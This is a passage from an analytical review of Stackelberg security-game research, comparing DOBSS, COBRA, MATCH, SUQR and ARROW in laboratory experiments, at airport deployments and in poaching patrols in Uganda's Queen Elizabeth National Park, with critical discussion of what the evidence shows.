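In a zero-sum game, any mistake by the attacker helps the defender, so the defender gains nothing by guarding against near-optimal choices. DOBSS, MAXIMIN and COBRA without α then give the same expected rewards. A terrorist who wants to do as much damage as possible may be closer to this case than to the first three sets, which the researchers designed so that small deviations would hurt the defender. The experiment shows that such deviations can ruin an average-case schedule, but it doesn't show how often real payoffs have this structure.

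The size of the payments also matters. When six doors are worth about 1.4 points each, choosing the wrong one costs a student a cent or two. Even doors 1 and 6, which DOBSS left unguarded, paid only about six cents less than the best door. An attacker with more at stake might calculate more carefully. But careful calculation would not settle a near-tie in the defender's favour, so DOBSS's assumption that attackers break ties that way would still be risky.

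COBRA's largest gains came from the thieves' misperception of the guard schedule. In the second set of payoffs, with no observations, raising α from 0 to 1 increased the average reward from −1.46 to 0.70. With α = 1, the pirates always guard the three doors that would look best if guards were evenly spread, and 25 of the 40 thieves chose one of them. A thief who knew the schedule could take 5 points from door 2 without risk, and the pirates would lose 10, so a defender using α = 1 would have to be confident that nobody was watching.

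The researchers had expected a constant α to do badly once people saw the exact odds, but it did well in the first two sets. In a second experiment with 40 more people, intermediate values of α did best in the three sets that were not zero-sum. The researchers suggest that people find very mixed schedules hard to evaluate. For the third set, where DOBSS had won, α = 0.5 earned −1.35 in separate tests, compared with −1.5 for DOBSS. The researchers chose that value after seeing DOBSS win, so the small lead is weak evidence of how well anyone could choose α in advance.

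### A limit on the cost of each mistake

COBRA protects the defender only against choices inside its margin. *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Pita, John and colleagues, 2012) replaces this cut-off with a sliding limit. Its program, MATCH, plans for an attacker who chooses the best target, but requires that no deviation make the defender lose more than β times what the attacker loses. With β = 1, an attacker who gives up 2 points by choosing badly can reduce the defender's payoff by at most 2 points. This rules out the DOBSS schedule in the pirate game, under which the thief could give up less than a tenth of a point and make the pirates lose about 5.

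The main rival was BRQR, which models attackers using quantal response. An attacker chooses each target with a probability proportional to e^(λU), where U is the attacker's expected payoff there and λ measures how reliably the attacker picks good targets. At λ = 0.76, a value fitted to earlier games, the model predicts that people choose a target about twice as often as one worth a point less. As λ grows, the modelled attacker approaches perfect rationality.

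BRQR is an average-case method applied to responses, since it weights each possible choice by its probability. MATCH limits the damage without assigning probabilities. If a type can be a complete pattern of behaviour, as Albrecht and colleagues define it, comparing BRQR with MATCH also compares averaging over behaviours with guarding against harmful ones.

Pita, John and colleagues tested six families of strategies with 253 people, who played 5,956 games online with full, limited or no observation. They used nine sets of payoffs with full observation and four in the other two conditions. Participants received $1.50 plus a bonus based on a small random sample of their games. The researchers included two games with an obvious best choice to identify people who were not paying attention.

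Nguyen, Yang and colleagues report in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* that MATCH significantly outperformed BRQR in a comparison on more than 100 sets of payoffs. BRQR described people's choices poorly, and it still did worse after researchers re-estimated its λ from plentiful data, even though nobody had tuned MATCH's β.

### How a better model overtook MATCH

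Nguyen and colleagues kept the random choice but replaced the expected payoff with a simpler score:

w₁ × cover + w₂ × reward + w₃ × penalty.

The subjective utility quantal response (SUQR) model adds the probability of a guard, the attacker's reward and the attacker's penalty, each with its own weight, whereas expected payoff multiplies the probability by the payoffs. The weights estimated from the choices of 33 people in ten games were −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15, respectively. Raising the probability of a guard by ten percentage points therefore deters an attacker about as much as lowering the reward by 2.7 points.

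On 100 other sets of payoffs, the researchers tested whether each model's predicted distribution of choices was statistically compatible with the real one. Quantal response passed in 8% of cases. SUQR did much better but still passed in only 51%. A version of SUQR that also included the defender's payoffs passed in 44%, so adding them did not help.

They then computed schedules against SUQR and compared them with MATCH on 22 payoff sets in a simulated airport game. The experiments involved 547 people and 11,102 games in all. The table shows the number of payoff sets in which one method's average reward was significantly higher than the other's.

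| Attackers and game | SUQR better | No significant difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, old weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The result in the first row reverses the earlier result in favour of MATCH, and it needed only a small training set. But the researchers chose the 22 payoff sets from 1,000 so that the methods would produce clearly different schedules. For a typical payoff set, the choice of method may matter less.

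#### Experts and larger games

The intelligence experts were current or former members of an elite unit of the Israeli Intelligence Corps. They resemble skilled attackers more closely than students or online workers do, though they were still playing for points. Fitting ordinary quantal response to their choices gave λ = 0.91, compared with 0.77 for online workers, so the experts chose somewhat better but remained far from perfect. SUQR schedules earned more than DOBSS schedules against them in all 22 sets, and the difference was significant in 19.

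The evidence from the experts against MATCH is weak. If each of the nine significant results were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as six to three would occur about half the time. The schedules also used weights estimated from online workers. When the researchers fitted new weights to the experts' choices, ten percentage points of cover offset only 2.0 points of reward, and penalties mattered more relative to rewards. They had too little access to the experts to test schedules based on these new weights.

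With the weights from the eight-target game, SUQR still beat MATCH on 24 targets, but by less than before, with eight wins and three losses. After the researchers re-estimated the weights from 388 data points in the larger game, SUQR had eleven wins and one loss.

#### When to trust the learned model

SUQR overtook MATCH because it had a better form than quantal response and because its data came from similar people playing similar games. Its advantage shrank when either the people or the game changed. In the one case where the researchers tried to restore it, a few hundred new observations were enough. A defender with no record of attacks, or a record from a different kind of attacker, has much less reason to prefer SUQR.

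Nguyen and colleagues also combined the learned model with the robust rule. Their modified MATCH measures an attacker's mistakes by the SUQR score and sets β by simulating attackers who follow SUQR. It beat the original MATCH in eight sets of payoffs and lost in one. Against SUQR schedules, it won in three sets and lost in five, a difference that could easily be chance. The modified version therefore kept most of the learned model's benefit while still limiting losses, although choosing β takes a lot of computation in large games.

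That hybrid resembles the data-biased poker strategies of Johanson and Bowling, which rely more on an opponent model where there are more observations. A security agency could similarly start with MATCH and rely more on a behavioural model as it recorded more attacks. Re-estimating the model between seasons would adapt the policy to the population of attackers, but not to the individual. Attackers who noticed this could also change their behaviour, which the paid players had no reason to do.

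### Airports and air marshals

Agencies began using security games before these laboratory contests. The ARMOR system has scheduled security staff at Los Angeles airport since August 2007, and the US Federal Air Marshals Service began using Stackelberg methods in October 2009, according to Pita, Jain and colleagues. Jain, Yin and colleagues name the Transportation Security Administration as another user. They also warn that the earlier strategies perform poorly when patrols deviate from the schedule or attackers observe it imperfectly.

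These deployments show that agencies can turn a random policy into working schedules. They are much weaker evidence that the policy reduces attacks. Serious attacks on airports are rare, and five years without one would still be compatible with an underlying rate of up to about 0.6 a year. An airport with a uniform or badly chosen schedule could easily have the same record. Attackers may also move to a different airport, and other security measures change over the same period.

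Pita, Jain and colleagues suggest that methods like COBRA could improve security at Los Angeles airport, which already used DOBSS, because DOBSS did so badly against some human players in the laboratory. That inference depends on whether terrorists make the same mistakes as students. An attacker who spends months watching an airport has far more time to find the best target than the thieves in the pirate game did, and may care more about the defender's loss.

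### Poachers in a Ugandan park

Poaching happens often enough to provide usable data. *Making the most of Our Regrets*, by Nguyen, Delle Fave and colleagues, uses a year of patrol records from Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park. The records contain 40,611 observations by rangers, including animals, poachers and signs of poaching. The paper divides the park into 2,423 cells of one square kilometre and counts 2,352 attacks in 2012.

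The researchers fitted several models to a random 80% of the attacks and tested them on the rest, ten times. The best was a version of SUQR that added the distance from the nearest of ten likely entry points. It scored 0.73, meaning that it would rank a randomly chosen attacked cell above a randomly chosen untouched one 73% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. Quantal response and the version of SUQR without distance both scored 0.67. A model that assumed poachers were perfectly rational did extremely badly.

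This is the best evidence here that a laboratory model can be informative about real offenders. However, a random split tests whether the model can fill gaps in one year's record, not whether it can predict the next year. Rangers also record only the poaching they find, so a cell they seldom visit may look safe. The model would then reflect rangers' movements as well as poachers'.

#### Regret over uncertain payoffs

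The defender also needs to know what each cell is worth to a poacher, which depends on how many animals are there. Animals move, and a small ranger force may have surveyed only part of a park. The study's algorithm, ARROW, therefore gives each reward and penalty a range and applies minimax regret to all the payoffs in those ranges. Each set of payoffs represents a type of poacher, so ARROW is robust to the type in a way that DOBSS, COBRA and MATCH are not. For each type, it still averages over the poacher's responses, which it predicts with SUQR.

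The study includes an example with one ranger and two sites. A successful poacher gains between 2 and 3 at the first site and between 5 and 7 at the second. A captured poacher loses up to 2 at the first site and between 9 and 10 at the second. The game is zero-sum, so the ranger gains whatever a captured poacher loses.

With the example's weights, ARROW sends the ranger to the first site 35% of the time and to the second 65%. The regret is largest if the rewards turn out to be 3 and 5 and the penalties 0 and 10. The ranger then averages −0.14, but could have averaged 2.06 by going to the first site 48% of the time, so the regret is 2.20. More patrols at the first site would have driven poachers towards the second, where catching them is worth much more.

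For a real park, ARROW builds up the list of difficult cases as it goes:

1. Draw some payoffs at random from their ranges and find the best schedule for each.
2. Find the schedule with the smallest maximum regret over the payoffs on the list.
3. Search the full ranges for payoffs that give this schedule a larger regret.
4. Add those payoffs to the list and repeat until the search finds nothing worse.

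The third step can miss the worst payoffs because it searches from a limited number of starting points, so the final regret figure is an estimate rather than a guarantee. A variant called ARROW-Perfect solves this step exactly and handles 800 targets in under a minute on average, whereas ARROW takes about 20 minutes for 200. But ARROW-Perfect assumes perfectly rational poachers, the model that fitted the park's data badly. It is meant for places with too little data to estimate a behavioural model.

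Rangers can also reduce uncertainty before they commit to a schedule. Nguyen and colleagues simulated a drone that surveyed three cells per flight and halved the uncertainty about those cells' payoffs. Flights over the cells that contributed most to the defender's regret reduced that regret significantly more than flights along random paths. The defender adapts here too, but by learning about the park rather than the poacher's behaviour.

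#### The comparison with past patrols

To evaluate ARROW, the researchers took ten random groups of 50 cells from the park and gave the animal densities uncertainty ranges 5 or 10 units wide. ARROW's schedules had significantly lower maximum regret than the rangers' past patrols at both widths.

The comparison favours ARROW by design. The algorithm minimises the same figure that the researchers used to judge it, under the same model of poachers, while the rangers had planned their patrols without that objective. A worse result would have meant that the solver had failed. The rangers did not walk the new routes in this test, so it shows the improvement predicted under the model but not how many animals the schedules would save.

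Even in a field test, the number of snares that rangers find would be hard to interpret. Suppose poachers set 100 snares and the old patrols find 20% of them. If new patrols deter half the poaching and find 50% of the remaining 50 snares, the count rises from 20 to 25. If poachers move to cells that rangers rarely visit, the count can fall without any reduction in poaching.

To rank the three kinds of policy, a trial could randomly assign similar areas to average-case, robust and adaptive schedules, with equal ranger hours in each. Separate teams would survey all the areas in the same way, including cells the patrols had skipped and land just outside the boundaries. The adaptive schedule would need several seasons, because its advantage depends on what rangers learn and on whether poachers change their habits in response.
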